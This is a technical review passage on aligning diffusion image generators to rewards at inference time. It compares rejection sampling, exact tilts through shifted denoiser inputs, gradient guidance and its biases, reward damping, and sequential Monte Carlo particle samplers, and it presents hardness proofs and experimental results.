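Applying rejection at each denoising step, instead of to whole images, can greatly reduce the computation needed. The sampler proposes a next state from the base model and accepts it with probability proportional to exp(V_{t−1}/α). If the proposal is rejected, the sampler redoes only that step, so the computation adds up across steps instead of multiplying. Suppose that r/α has a variance of 9 that builds up evenly over 28 steps. Each step then contributes 0.32, and its useful fraction is exp(−0.32), or 73%, compared with 0.012% for whole images. This calculation assumes exact soft values.

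*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate v̂_t of V_t/α. If r/α lies between −B and B, accepting each proposal with probability exp(v̂_{t−1} − B) samples exactly from the process that the estimates define. The distribution of the final images differs from p* in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event) by at most ½e^{2B} times the square root of the summed mean squared errors of v̂_t. The fixed ceiling B wastes proposals because most noisy images cannot reach it. The only general bound on the number of proposals is e^{2B} per step, and B doubles whenever α halves.

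The learned baseline replaces B with a ceiling that depends on the current noisy image. It consists of a prediction b of the next value plus a safety margin m, which comes from Chernoff's inequality,

Pr[v̂ − b ≥ m] ≤ e^{−km} E[e^{k(v̂ − b)}]

The user chooses a small probability δ, and m is set so that the right-hand side equals δ. Training selects b and k to keep the sampling error low. The acceptance probability is capped at one for proposals above the ceiling, which biases the sampler slightly against the best states. A smaller δ reduces this bias but requires more proposals.

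In a two-dimensional test, the reward region held about 0.1% of the base probability. The learned baseline gave nearly the same results as fixed-ceiling rejection, but used 5.5 times the computation of an ordinary run rather than 69 times. The samples from both differed visibly from p* because both methods used the same imperfect value estimates. The other experiments used LLaDA-8B, a text diffusion model, so the savings on image generators have not been measured.

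### Targets that no fast sampler can reach

Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no algorithm can in general avoid both the huge pools and the value estimates. They consider the reward r(x) = −‖Ax − y‖²/(2β²) at α = 1, which favours images consistent with m noisy measurements y. Filling in the missing part of a picture is one such problem.

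The assumption is that one-way functions exist. Such a function f is quick to compute, but no polynomial-time algorithm can invert it on typical inputs. If each "image" consists of a random string s followed by f(s), it is easy to generate one by choosing s and then computing f(s). Generating one whose second half equals a given z requires finding an s with f(s) = z, which means inverting f.

This simple version is incomplete because the denoiser might be hard to compute at intermediate noise levels. Gupta and colleagues therefore encode each bit of f(s) in the position of a fine comb. Each coordinate follows a bell curve restricted to evenly spaced points, and the bit determines whether the points shift by half a spacing. Heavy noise blurs the comb into an ordinary bell curve, so the denoiser does not need to compute f. Under light noise, it can round to the nearest point. A network of polynomial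 size can approximate the score at every noise level, and ordinary sampling is provably fast. Measuring the comb coordinates precisely still reveals f(s), and any accurate sampler of the tilted distribution would invert f. Importance resampling and particle methods therefore need more than polynomially many samples on such problems.

A second theorem makes the stronger assumption that inverting some one-way function on m bits takes time exponential in m. Under this assumption, sampling the target also takes time exponential in m, and rejection sampling is close to the best possible method. Whether a given function meets the assumption depends partly on how fast one can solve 3-SAT, a basic problem of satisfying logical constraints.

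One can write the equation f(s) = z as a 3-SAT problem whose size is proportional to that of the circuit computing f. If the circuit's size is proportional to m, any subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT would also invert f in subexponential time, and f would then fail the theorem's assumption. Circuits of this size can compute any function whose output bits each depend on a fixed number of input bits. Gupta and colleagues mention such functions when they extend their results to shallow networks. If f needs a larger circuit, the 3-SAT problem can have many more than m variables, so the algorithm may not invert f that quickly. The first theorem assumes only superpolynomial hardness, which could hold even if 3-SAT had a subexponential algorithm.

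### Which quadratic rewards are hard

*Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) studies which rewards make the target easy or hard to sample, assuming exact scores and images of bounded size. With a linear reward, r(x) = a·x, sampling is always easy, and the next part derives why. With a quadratic reward, it can be easy or hard, depending on the reward's sign and how many directions it involves.

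Take a reward that rises quadratically in a few directions, r(x)/α = ½‖Lx‖², where the matrix L has k rows. A Gaussian identity, the Hubbard–Stratonovich transform, turns its exponential into an average of linear ones,

exp(½‖Lx‖²) = E_z[exp(z·Lx)], with z a standard Gaussian vector of length k

The target is therefore a mixture of linear tilts. The sampler picks z, then draws from the linear tilt that z defines. To pick z correctly, it needs the normalizing constant of each linear tilt. It estimates these constants over a grid of values of z, moving in small steps from one tilt to the next. The grid grows exponentially with k, so the method is fast only when k is small. Sampling is hard if k can be large, because a fast sampler could solve the graph problem MAX-CUT.

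Sampling the target can be hard even when the reward falls quadratically along a single direction. The proof uses PARTITION, the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Let w be the list, and let the base distribution be uniform over all strings x of d signs, so that x solves the problem when w·x = 0. With the tilt r(x)/α = −(d + 5)(w·x)², every solution has weight 1 and every other string has weight at most e^{−(d+5)}. There are 2^d strings, so if a solution exists, solutions have at least 200/201 of the target's probability, and a fast, accurate sampler would almost certainly return one.

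PARTITION is NP-complete, so such a sampler would put NP inside BPP, the class of problems that randomized algorithms solve in polynomial time, which most computer scientists think is unlikely. The proof needs lists with exponentially large numbers, so it does not rule out an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the magnitude of the reward's coefficients, though Moitra and colleagues doubt that one exists.

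These are worst-case results about specially constructed distributions. They rule out any method that is fast and accurate for every generator and reward, but they don't show that tilting FLUX.1-dev by a preference score is hard. Any guarantee of fast, accurate sampling must therefore rely on some special property of the generator or the reward.

### Rewards that only shift the denoiser's input

For some rewards, a small change to the denoiser's input gives the exact answer. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a clean image x_0 given x_t is proportional to p(x_0) exp(−‖x_t − c_t x_0‖²/(2σ_t²)). Expanding the square and dropping the part without x_0 leaves

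p(x_0) exp(u·x_0 − (k/2)‖x_0‖²), where u = c_t x_t/σ_t² and k = c_t²/σ_t²

The number k is now the signal-to-noise ratio. So the distribution that the denoiser averages over is already a tilt of p, with one linear and one quadratic term. Suppose the reward has the same form,

r(x)/α = a·x − (γ/2)‖x‖², with γ ≥ 0

Multiplying by exp(r(x_0)/α) changes u to u + a and k to k + γ and leaves everything else alone. If D(u, k) is the base denoiser in these coordinates, the denoiser of p* is

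D*(u, k) = D(u + a, k + γ)

At each step, the sampler finds the noise level s with signal-to-noise ratio k + γ, gives the network the image c_s(u + a)/(k + γ), and uses the output to take the next step from the original x_t. This requires one network call per step, as in ordinary sampling, and no reward gradient. When γ = 0, the noise level stays the same and the input becomes x_t + (σ_t²/c_t)a, which is the linear result of Moitra and colleagues. *Technical Note on Relating Scores of Tilted Distributions* (McDonald, 2026) gives explicit formulas that include the quadratic term.

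The hardness result does not apply to the quadratic term here because the term is the same in all directions, like Gaussian noise. Training the denoiser already accounts for penalties on ‖x‖², but not for penalties on (w·x)² with an arbitrary w.

Few useful rewards are linear in pixels, but some are linear in an image's CLIP vector, including the LAION aesthetic score and, for a fixed prompt, PickScore, which uses its own version of CLIP. Karczewski and colleagues trained a model on ImageNet that denoises an image and its CLIP vector together, with independent noise levels, so that they could shift only the vector's input. The table compares samplers on this model. Precision is the share of images that resemble some real image of the class (new real photographs score 0.87), and diversity is one minus the average similarity between images of a class.

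| Sampler | Aesthetic score | Precision | Diversity | GPU-seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.71 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Best of 16 | 5.41 | 0.60 | 0.50 | about 5 |
| Plug-in gradient, λ = 3.5 | 5.47 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 3.8 |
| Shifted input, λ = 3.5 | 5.37 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Shifted input, λ = 12 | 5.81 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.31 |

Up to λ = 3.5, the shifted sampler also matched the score and precision of the exact tilt, which Karczewski and colleagues estimated with the reweighted pools described above. They could not check stronger tilts because the effective sample size was too small. At λ = 12, diversity was almost back to the base level but precision had dropped, so some of that diversity may come from unrealistic images.

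The tilt acts on the generated CLIP vector, and the finished picture may not match that vector. At λ = 10, the vectors' average score was about nine within-class standard deviations above normal, but the similarity between the generated vector and the CLIP vector of the finished picture had fallen from 0.82 to 0.72.

For a reward that isn't linear in the CLIP vector, one can fit a linear approximation and tilt the base model by that instead. If the reward and its approximation are jointly Gaussian under the base model, the tilted distribution's KL divergence from the true target is (1 − R²) times the base model's, where R² is the share of the reward's variance that the approximation explains.

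### When the shifted input is unfamiliar

The formula for D* holds for a perfect denoiser. A trained network is accurate on average over noisy versions of base images, and the shifted inputs may be very different from those. The problem is worst for purely linear rewards at the start of sampling, because the shift (σ_t²/c_t)a grows without limit as c_t approaches zero. At c_t = 0.1, it is about ten times a.

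Karczewski and colleagues reduce the shift with a small quadratic term, whose size is set by γ. Their CLIP vectors all have length one, so the term is the same for every image and the target doesn't depend on γ. The samples still did, because the denoiser was imperfect. They followed the exact tilt of the vector's score most closely when γ was between 0.03 and 0.1, but values above 0.01 produced fewer images of the requested class, so Karczewski and colleagues chose 0.01.

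In *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models*, McDonald and Bartlett (2026) change the training instead. Their data are strings of +1s and −1s, and they append the reward, also +1 or −1, as an extra coordinate. Tilting by the reward is then linear in that coordinate, and the quadratic terms cancel because all the strings have the same Euclidean norm. A strong tilt makes the reward coordinate of the input much larger than the others, which rarely happens in ordinary training. They therefore rescale the coordinates at random during training, often enlarging the reward's, and adjust the inputs so that the network still learns the same denoiser.

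Small Sudoku puzzles show how much network error remains. There are 288 valid 4×4 grids, all equally likely under the target. In 3,000 valid grids sampled with the exact denoiser, all 288 appeared, and the counts passed a test of uniformity (p = 0.60). With the trained network, 287 appeared, but the counts failed the test (p < 0.0001). On handwritten digits, one version of the sampler produced the requested digit 57.8% of the time at a mild tilt, compared with an exact figure of 45.9%. Another version matched the exact figure to within the margin of error at the same tilt. Someone who checked only that the reward went up would miss both errors.

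### Convex rewards, and moving images instead of reweighting them

Linear tilts can also serve as building blocks for other rewards. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, consider r(x)/α = f(Ax), where A reduces the image to k numbers and f is convex, meaning that it curves upwards. A convex function lies on or above each of its tangent planes. The method takes n tangent planes ℓ_i at a grid of points and combines them into

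G = 1 + log Σ exp(ℓ_i)

With a fine enough grid, G lies above f everywhere, by at most 1 + log n. The exponential of G is a sum of exponentials of linear functions, so tilting by G gives a mixture of linear tilts, which the sampler can draw from. Rejection sampling then gives exact samples from the target by keeping each draw with probability exp(f − G), which is never below 1/(en).

The number of planes can be as large as (1 + 4LR)^k, where L bounds the slope of f and R bounds the size of Ax. With LR = 5, that is 441 planes for k = 2 and about 17 trillion for k = 10. The running time grows only polynomially with the number of pixels. The guarantee again assumes exact scores. A general preference network is also neither convex nor a function of a few linear features.

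The same work asks what happens if one measures closeness to the base model differently. The squared Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average squared distance over which one must move probability to turn one into the other. If this distance replaces the KL divergence, with a price κ per unit, the best sampler takes each base image x and moves it to the y that maximises

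r(y) − κ‖x − y‖²

In one example, the base distribution has two equal modes at −2 and 2, each with standard deviation 0.7, and r(x) = −0.15(x − 2)². The KL solution at α = 1 puts 89% of the probability in the right mode and moves the left mode only to −1.49. The Wasserstein solution with κ = 0.15 sends each x to 1 + x/2. Each mode keeps half the probability and becomes half as wide, but the left one moves to 0, where the base density is about 3% of its peak. The KL solution reweights images that the base model makes and can almost lose a mode, whereas the Wasserstein solution moves them, which keeps every mode but can produce images the base model hardly ever makes.

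The PARTITION example also becomes easier. Its reward is concave, so r(y) − κ‖x − y‖² has a single peak, which standard optimisation finds quickly. The example was intractable because the target was a reweighted distribution.

An experiment by Karczewski and colleagues compares the two approaches using Kandinsky 2.2, which generates a CLIP vector from the prompt and then decodes it into a picture. They rewarded vectors close to that of a reference painting, and compared the exact-tilt formula with linear interpolation between each generated vector and the painting's. For this reward, linear interpolation is the Wasserstein solution, since the best y is a weighted average of x and the reference. At the best strength for each method, 48% of the tilted images matched both their own prompt and their own painting more closely than any of the alternatives, compared with 89% of the interpolated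 ones. The tilted images tended to either keep the prompt or copy the painting, as expected if the tilt shifts weight between two modes. At matched distances from the painting, every interpolated vector had a length outside the range of ordinary samples, compared with at most 7% of the tilted ones. The decoder still turned the interpolated vectors into better combinations of prompt and style.

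## Does gradient guidance sample the target?

Gradient guidance adds a correction to the base model's score at every denoising step and leaves the rest of the sampler unchanged. If the correction is (1/α)∇V_t, where V_t is the soft value, the images follow p*. Nobody can compute that gradient for a real generator, so each version of guidance uses another gradient in its place. *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (Ouyang, Xie et al., 2026) presents several of these gradients as substitutes for (1/α)∇V_t.

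Classifier guidance uses a classifier trained on noisy images and adds w ∇log p_t(y | x_t), where y is the label the user wants and w is a weight. Classifier-free guidance obtains the same gradient without a classifier. By Bayes' rule, ∇log p_t(y | x) = ∇log p_t(x | y) − ∇log p_t(x), so a network that can denoise both with and without the prompt supplies everything needed, and the guided score is

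w ∇log p_t(x | y) + (1 − w) ∇log p_t(x)

At w = 1 this is the ordinary conditional model. Text-to-image systems commonly use larger weights, which give sharper pictures that follow the prompt more literally. Reward-gradient guidance adds λ∇r(x̂_0(x_t)), the scaled gradient of the plug-in estimate. Many papers call this guidance DPS, after diffusion posterior sampling, which introduced it for tasks such as deblurring.

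### Why classifier-free guidance misses its own target

On clean images, the guided score is exactly the score of p(x) p(y | x)^w, which is a tilt of the unconditional distribution with reward log p(y | x) and strength w. On noisy images, the correction for that tilt is the gradient of

log E[p(y | x_0)^w | x_t]

but guidance uses the gradient of w log E[p(y | x_0) | x_t]. The two agree at w = 1. Otherwise they generally differ, because the average of a power is not the power of the average. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, describe the same mismatch by saying that noising and tilting do not commute: the noised version of a product of distributions is not the product of their noised versions.

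When two classes share no images, every clean image x_0 has p(y | x_0) equal to 0 or 1, and raising that probability to a positive power w doesn't change it. The target and the correction needed to sample it are therefore the same for every positive w, but guidance multiplies the correction by w. For two classes that are intervals on a line, Chidambaram and colleagues prove that a large w drives nearly all samples to the edge of the wanted class farthest from the other class. Images at that edge are no more typical of the class than any others.

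They prove a similar result for an equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1 and means −1 and 1. The guided ODE for the right-hand class is short enough to write down. If c is the share of the signal in the noisy sample, rising from 0 to 1, then

dx/dc = w − (w − 1) tanh(cx)

While cx is small, the sample moves right at about w times the speed of the ordinary conditional sampler, and it slows only when the noisy sample clearly belongs to the right-hand class. At w = 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, solving this equation gives guided samples with a median of about 3.1, while the tilted distribution's median is about 1.7. For large w, nearly all guided samples lie beyond √(w − 1), but the position of the target's peak grows only like half the logarithm of w.

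These results assume perfect scores. Chidambaram and colleagues also construct examples in which any score error, however small on average, sends samples outside the data once w is large enough. The sampling path first moves past the edge of the data, into a region where the network had little training, and may not return. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) extends the analysis to many classes in high dimensions and finds that samples drift to the edge only for classes on the surface of the arrangement. The drift is therefore less general than the two-class examples suggest, since two classes on a line are both on the surface.

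Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive the distribution that the deterministic sampler does produce. It is the intended product multiplied by

exp(−½ w(w − 1) ∫ g_s² ‖∇log p_s(x_s | y) − ∇log p_s(x_s)‖² ds)

where the integral runs along the path that leads to the image. For w above 1, this factor penalises images whose paths cross regions where the conditional and unconditional scores disagree. In the example with two separate classes, the product doesn't depend on w, so this factor must account for the whole drift to the edge. Running Langevin steps at each noise level can repair the mismatch, at extra cost. Jiang and Ma instead use the formula to design a weight that varies over time, which gives a better trade-off between diversity and fidelity on three Stable Diffusion models. They chose it for image quality, and it still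 doesn't sample the product.

Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) model the same method differently in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*. They treat the conditional distribution as a mixture of Gaussians at equal distances from a centre, and the unconditional one as a single Gaussian at that centre, with the same covariance as each mode of the mixture. They make the unconditional distribution simpler because unconditional networks usually produce worse images. In this model, guidance multiplies each mode's offset from the centre and its variance by w. But producing that stretched mixture would require starting noise with w times the variance the sampler uses, so the actual samples crowd around the image produced from zero noise. They derive a limit on this crowding, and they found both the exaggerated features and a limited loss of variety in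 large pretrained image models.

### One mode, pulled too hard

A learned reward adds another source of error to the gradient. Dandapanthula and Boffi isolate this error in a simple setting, where the base distribution is a single Gaussian with mean μ and variance s², and the reward is r(x) = −(x − a)². Given a noisy sample x_t, the distribution of possible clean samples is also Gaussian. Its mean m(x_t) is the posterior-mean estimate, and its variance v_t falls from s² at pure noise to zero at the end of sampling.

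Suppose the sampler draws one ending, differentiates its reward with respect to x_t, and adds the result. Averaged over the draws, this one-sample plug-in correction is

−2λ ∇m(x_t) (m(x_t) − a)

Scoring the posterior-mean estimate gives the same expression here. The exact correction follows from a Gaussian integral for E[exp(λr(x_0)) | x_t] and is

−2λ ∇m(x_t) (m(x_t) − a) / (1 + 2λv_t)

So the plug-in points in the right direction but is too strong by a factor of 1 + 2λv_t. With s² = λ = 1, it is three times too strong at the start and correct only at the end.

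The effect on variance follows by adding up small steps. As v_t falls by a small amount dv, the plug-in lowers the logarithm of the samples' variance by 2λ dv more than unguided sampling would, and the exact correction lowers it by 2λ dv/(1 + 2λv). Summing from s² down to zero gives a final variance of

s² exp(−2λs²) for the plug-in, and s²/(1 + 2λs²) for the exact tilt

With s² = λ = 1, the exact tilt keeps a third of the variance, as before, and moves the mean two thirds of the way from μ to a. The plug-in keeps 0.135 of the variance and moves the mean 1.08 times the distance from μ to a, past the point where the reward is highest. The mean overshoots because m(x_t) averages over all endings and so lies closer to μ than the point where the ODE will take x_t. When m(x_t) reaches a, the ODE is already taking x_t to a point beyond a.

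This analysis by Dandapanthula and Boffi shows that over-optimisation can occur without a flaw in the reward model. Even when the reward is a parabola and the denoiser is perfect, the samples are too close together and in the wrong place.

### Why more endings help so little

One possible remedy is to draw k endings and differentiate the logarithm of their average exponentiated reward, but for finite k the sampled soft value and its gradient are both biased. Ouyang and colleagues nevertheless list this estimate as unbiased. Taking smaller denoising steps averages out the random errors along the path but leaves the bias, which depends on k.

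In the Gaussian example, each ending is m(x_t) plus √v_t times a standard Gaussian draw. The gradient with k endings is then the one-sample gradient plus a multiple of a weighted average of the k draws that gives more weight to endings with higher reward. This average can't exceed the largest draw, whose expected value is at most √(2 log k), or about 2.0 for eight endings and 3.7 for a thousand.

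But the correction the plug-in needs grows in proportion to the distance between m(x_t) and a, so when a is distant, k must grow exponentially with the square of that distance. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove a corresponding result for the final samples: those made with k endings can be paired with those made with one so that no pair is farther apart than a constant times √(log k). This limits how much extra endings can help. A few endings may still give a good result when a is close, and the estimate converges to the exact correction as k goes to infinity.

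### Two modes, and no preference between them

To test whether guidance can favor one mode over another, Dandapanthula and Boffi take two equally likely Gaussian modes at −μ and μ and a step reward, which is −R for negative x and zero otherwise. Under the target, the probability of positive x is 1/(1 + e^{−λR}), which approaches one as R grows. Plug-in guidance with any finite k leaves the split at 50/50. The reward is flat except at the step, so its gradient at a sampled ending is zero and guidance doesn't change the sampler.

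An exact value gradient would choose the mode, even with this reward. The soft value satisfies

exp(V_t(x_t)/α) = 1 − (1 − e^{−λR}) Pr[x_0 < 0 | x_t]

and the probability on the right changes smoothly with x_t, because noise blurs the step. Its gradient pushes the sample towards the positive side while the mode is still undecided. The plug-in loses this information when it differentiates the reward at each ending separately. An estimator that compares the reward-weighted average of the endings with their plain average, as one of Potaptchik and colleagues' does, would give a push in the right direction whenever the endings fall in both modes.

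The step reward is an extreme case. With a smooth reward bump centred at 3 and modes at −5 and 5, plug-in guidance shifted samples towards the positive mode. But the difficulty remains whenever modes are far apart, because most sampled endings belong to the mode that x_t is already moving towards. The exact correction weights each mode's pull by its probability and its expected exponentiated reward, so a distant mode can still attract the sample if its reward is high enough.

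Running the guided sampler n times and keeping the highest-reward result raises the share of positive samples to 1 − 2^{−n}, since the result is negative only if all n runs are. This share does not depend on λ or R. At λR = 1, the target has 73% of its probability on the positive side, while selection gives 75% with two runs and 94% with four. Selection can therefore restore the right balance between modes only with the right n, and in a real problem the right balance is unknown.

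### Damping the reward

For the bias within a mode, the Gaussian formulas suggest a direct repair. Dandapanthula and Boffi replace the constant strength λ with

λ_t = λ / (1 + 2λv_t), where v_t = s²t² / (t² + (1 − t)²s²)

for a flow model with noise level t. This reward damping is weak guidance at first and full strength at the end, and it takes no extra computation. It makes the plug-in exact for a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction. A smaller constant strength can't do the same. With s² = 1 and a target strength of 1, a constant 0.55 gives the correct variance of one third, but moves the mean 77% of the way to a instead of 67%. For real images the variance s² is unknown, so it becomes a setting to tune.

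Dandapanthula and Boffi also tested damping on a two-dimensional checkerboard, where the base distribution is uniform over 18 squares, the reward is a Gaussian bump, and λ = 10. Rejection sampling gives exact samples for comparison. The table shows the results they report, with total variance summed over both coordinates.

| Method | Mean reward | Total variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tilt | 0.914 | 0.457 |
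| Plug-in, one ending | 0.764 | 1.930 |
| Plug-in, eight endings | 0.804 | 1.397 |
| Best of 2 | 0.914 | 0.520 |
| Best of 4 | 0.978 | 0.107 |
| Best of 4, damped | 0.920 | 0.429 |

Plug-in guidance gives too low a reward and too much variance here, the reverse of the single-Gaussian result, because many samples stay in squares far from the bump. Best of 2 nearly matches the exact tilt, while best of 4 goes well past it unless damping corrects the overshoot. So the combination can come close to the target, but choosing the settings requires knowing the target.

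The image experiments use FLUX.1-dev. With a reward for blueness, ordinary guidance washed the orange out of a fox's fur, while damped guidance kept the fur orange and turned the sweater and background blue. With a reward for brightness in one corner, ordinary guidance removed a welder from the scene, while damped guidance kept the welder. With ImageReward, ordinary guidance produced an archaeologist without the brush specified in the prompt, while damped guidance included it. These comparisons use four images per setting, judged by eye. Because there are no exact samples from the FLUX tilt for reference, the comparisons show that damping makes better pictures but not that it brings them closer to p*. The sampler also rescales each gradient to length one and applies guidance at only five of the 28 steps, so its λ no longer corresponds to a temperature.

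One FLUX experiment with numerical results used a prompt for a diner with a neon sign that reads "ECLIPSE DINER". The reward was a vision-language model's confidence that "ECLIPSE" was clearly legible. Average confidence was 0.78 without guidance, 0.63 with ordinary plug-in guidance and 0.83 with damped guidance, so ordinary guidance lowered the reward it was meant to raise. Picking the best of 16 images gave 0.90 without guidance and 0.91 with damped guidance. That difference is well within the margin of error, so selection accounts for nearly all of the improvement from 0.78 to 0.91.

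### Guidance that gives up the tilt

Some guidance methods published in 2026 pursue high reward by other routes, and the papers differ in how much they claim about the target. In *How to Guide Your Flow*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) explicitly abandon the tilt. Their method, Flow Map Reward Guidance (FMRG), starts from a control problem. The starting noise is fixed, and the deterministic path is pushed to maximise the final reward minus the total squared push divided by 2λ. The exact solution depends on where the guided path will end, so they instead use the endpoint of the unguided path, which a flow map computes in one evaluation, and follow the gradient of its reward. Replacing the flow map with a single rough step gives DPS, so Huang and colleagues regard DPS as an approximation to this control problem rather than to the tilt.

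Because each starting noise keeps its own path, FMRG moves images instead of reweighting them, much like the Wasserstein solution of Moitra and colleagues. It also greatly reduces their variance, leaving only e^{−2π}, or about 0.002, in the Gaussian example with s² = λ = 1. The λ here sets the penalty on the push along the path, so it isn't directly comparable with the λ of the tilt. Stopping the guidance early, while the image is still mostly noise, restores some of the variance. Dandapanthula and Boffi show that damping cannot correct FMRG towards the tilt. FMRG also has the same trouble choosing between distant modes.

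Gradient guidance is efficient as an optimiser. On a flow-map version of FLUX.1-dev, FMRG raised the GenEval score from 0.67 to 0.77 with 20 network evaluations and to 0.80 with 100. A particle method that does target the tilted distribution needed 1,400 evaluations to reach 0.77.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment*, claim a looser connection to the tilt. Their method, BoNG, denoises N images in parallel. At selected steps it scores the denoiser's current guess for each image, finds the best guess x̂_best, and adds

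(x̂_best − x̂_i) / σ_t²

to the score of every image i. (Their noise process has c_t = 1.) This needs no reward gradient and no additional denoiser calls. They prove that it is the limit, as λ goes to infinity, of a sample-based estimate of the tilt's correction, with the N guesses in place of properly sampled endings. In that limit the reward outweighs everything else, including how plausible the best guess is as an ending for x_t. The target itself also shrinks to the highest-reward images, so the theorem offers no way to sample a tilt at an ordinary temperature.

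With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and four images per prompt, BoNG raised the average ImageReward score from about zero to 0.51 and GenEval from 0.43 to 0.51. The time for all four images rose only from 7.1 to 8.1 seconds. LiDAR reached 0.38 on ImageReward and 0.48 on GenEval in 13.4 seconds. Universal Guidance, an older gradient method, raised ImageReward to 0.33 but lowered GenEval, which measures prompt-following, to 0.36. BoNG works only in a window of steps that differs between models and has to be found for each one, because the guesses are too blurry to score before the window and the layout is already settled after it.

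Hwang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *NoiseTilt*, state the KL-regularised objective as their goal and then make two replacements. They use the plug-in estimate for the soft value, and they put its gradient into the random part of the denoising step. An operation called whitening first turns the gradient into a vector w_t that statistically resembles Gaussian noise. The sampler then mixes it with fresh noise z,

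√ρ w_t + √(1 − ρ) z

and uses the mixture where the base sampler would use z alone. Their argument is that ordinary guidance shifts the mean of each step and so takes the image to places where the denoiser had no training. On an aesthetic reward, this method surpassed with 25 denoiser evaluations what the best competitor reached with 500.

But the exact correction also shifts the mean when steps are short, so a shift is not itself an error. The noise-tilted step, however, contains no temperature, only the mixing weight ρ, and whitening fixes the length of the push however steep the reward is. If ρ stays constant as the steps get smaller, each push shrinks only as the square root of the step size, so pushes in a consistent direction add up to a larger total as the number of steps grows. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that the method achieves higher reward at good image quality,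 and more computation doesn't bring its samples closer to p*.

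## Do particle samplers reach the target?

Particle samplers converge to the tilted distribution p* as the number of particles grows, even if they use the same crude value estimates that bias gradient guidance. A particle is one image in progress. The sampler denoises K particles in parallel and periodically copies the promising ones and drops others. Statisticians call this sequential Monte Carlo, or SMC.

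In the basic version, each particle first takes a random step of the base model from x_t to x_{t−1}. The sampler then gives it the weight

w = exp((v̂_{t−1}(x_{t−1}) − v̂_t(x_t))/α)

where v̂_t is any estimate of the soft value V_t. Finally it resamples, which means that it draws K particles from the current K, with replacement and with probability proportional to weight. The new particles have equal weights, and the cycle starts again.

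This works because multiplying the weights along a trajectory from noise to image cancels every intermediate estimate, which occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the initial noise has weight exp(v̂_T(x_T)/α), the product is exp(v̂_0(x_0)/α). Setting the last estimate equal to the true reward makes this exp(r(x_0)/α), whatever the earlier estimates were. The procedure therefore tilts the base model's trajectories by the exponentiated reward of their final images, and those images follow p* in the limit of large K.

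The quality of the estimates determines how large K must be. If v̂_t is zero until the last step, all earlier weights are equal, and SMC reduces to importance resampling of finished images. With the exact V_t, the Bellman recursion ensures that, from every x_t, the weights for the next step average to one, so they vary only because of the random sampling in that step.

The base steps must be random. Under the deterministic ODE, all copies of a particle would end as the same image.

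### One step with four particles

The table shows four particles at α = 1. The last column is four times each particle's share of the total weight.

| Particle | Estimate before | Estimate after | Weight | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.01 | 1.79 |
| C | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| D | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Particle D has the highest estimate but only a moderate weight, because earlier steps already accounted for that estimate. The simplest rule, multinomial resampling, makes four independent draws with these probabilities. A typical result is A, B, B, D. Fresh noise then makes the two copies of B diverge. But the draws miss B 9% of the time, and on average only 2.5 of the four particles survive.

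### Correcting for guidance

When high rewards are rare, base steps seldom lead to them. The sampler can propose steps from another distribution q instead, such as a guided one, if it multiplies each weight by p(x_{t−1} | x_t)/q(x_{t−1} | x_t). For Gaussian steps with the same standard deviation σ, where guidance shifts the mean by a distance δ, this factor is

exp(−δz/σ − δ²/(2σ²))

where z is the standard Gaussian noise in the direction of the shift. The factor takes away the extra probability that guidance gave to the step. Errors in the guidance then affect how many particles the sampler needs, but not where it converges.

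In *Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models*, Wu, Trippe and colleagues (2023) used this correction in the Twisted Diffusion Sampler (TDS). The reward is the log-likelihood of a label or measurement, with α = 1. TDS uses the plug-in estimate as v̂_t and guides the proposals with its gradient. They prove that, as K grows, the weighted share of particles in any set of images converges to that set's target probability. They don't assume that the plug-in estimate is accurate.

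It needs conditions that keep the weights bounded. The last estimate must be the true log-likelihood, and both the ratios of successive likelihood estimates and the gradients must be bounded. The proposals must also be slightly noisier than the base steps, because with equal noise the factor above grows without limit as z points further against the shift. Wu and colleagues think the extra noise is probably unnecessary and used equal noise in their experiments. They regard the condition on gradients as the strongest, because a denoiser's output can change sharply when little noise is left.

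In a two-dimensional test with known answers, the particle sampler's squared error in estimating the target's mean fell in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of particles. Gradient guidance had a substantial error that didn't shrink with more samples. On handwritten digits, with a classifier as the likelihood, accuracy rose with K and was nearly perfect at 64 particles. Weighting guided trajectories only at the end did about as well as resampling along the way, so the correction for guidance seems to have mattered more here than the resampling. The same classifier defined the target and measured the accuracy, and accuracy doesn't measure variety, so 64 copies of one good "7" would also have scored perfectly.

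### Potentials, and two departures from the target

*A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) introduces Feynman–Kac steering, which allows any sequence of weights, called potentials, whose product along a trajectory is exp(λr(x_0)). The weight used above is the paper's "difference" potential. The "max" potential is exp(λ × the highest estimate so far), with a division at the last step that cancels the accumulated weights so that the product is correct. It suits rewards with a ceiling, because under the difference potential a particle that reaches the ceiling early can't gain any more weight.

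However, the formula they give for their image experiments uses the maximum at the last step too, without the division. With resampling at five points, a trajectory whose estimates all equal its final reward r would get a total weight of exp(5λr), so the nominal λ of 10 would act like a λ of 50.

The main results also depart from the target because they use only the highest-reward particle from each run. The table gives these results for λ = 10.

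| Generator | Sampler | GenEval | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | One image | 0.510 | 0.372 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Best of 4 | 0.617 | 0.888 |
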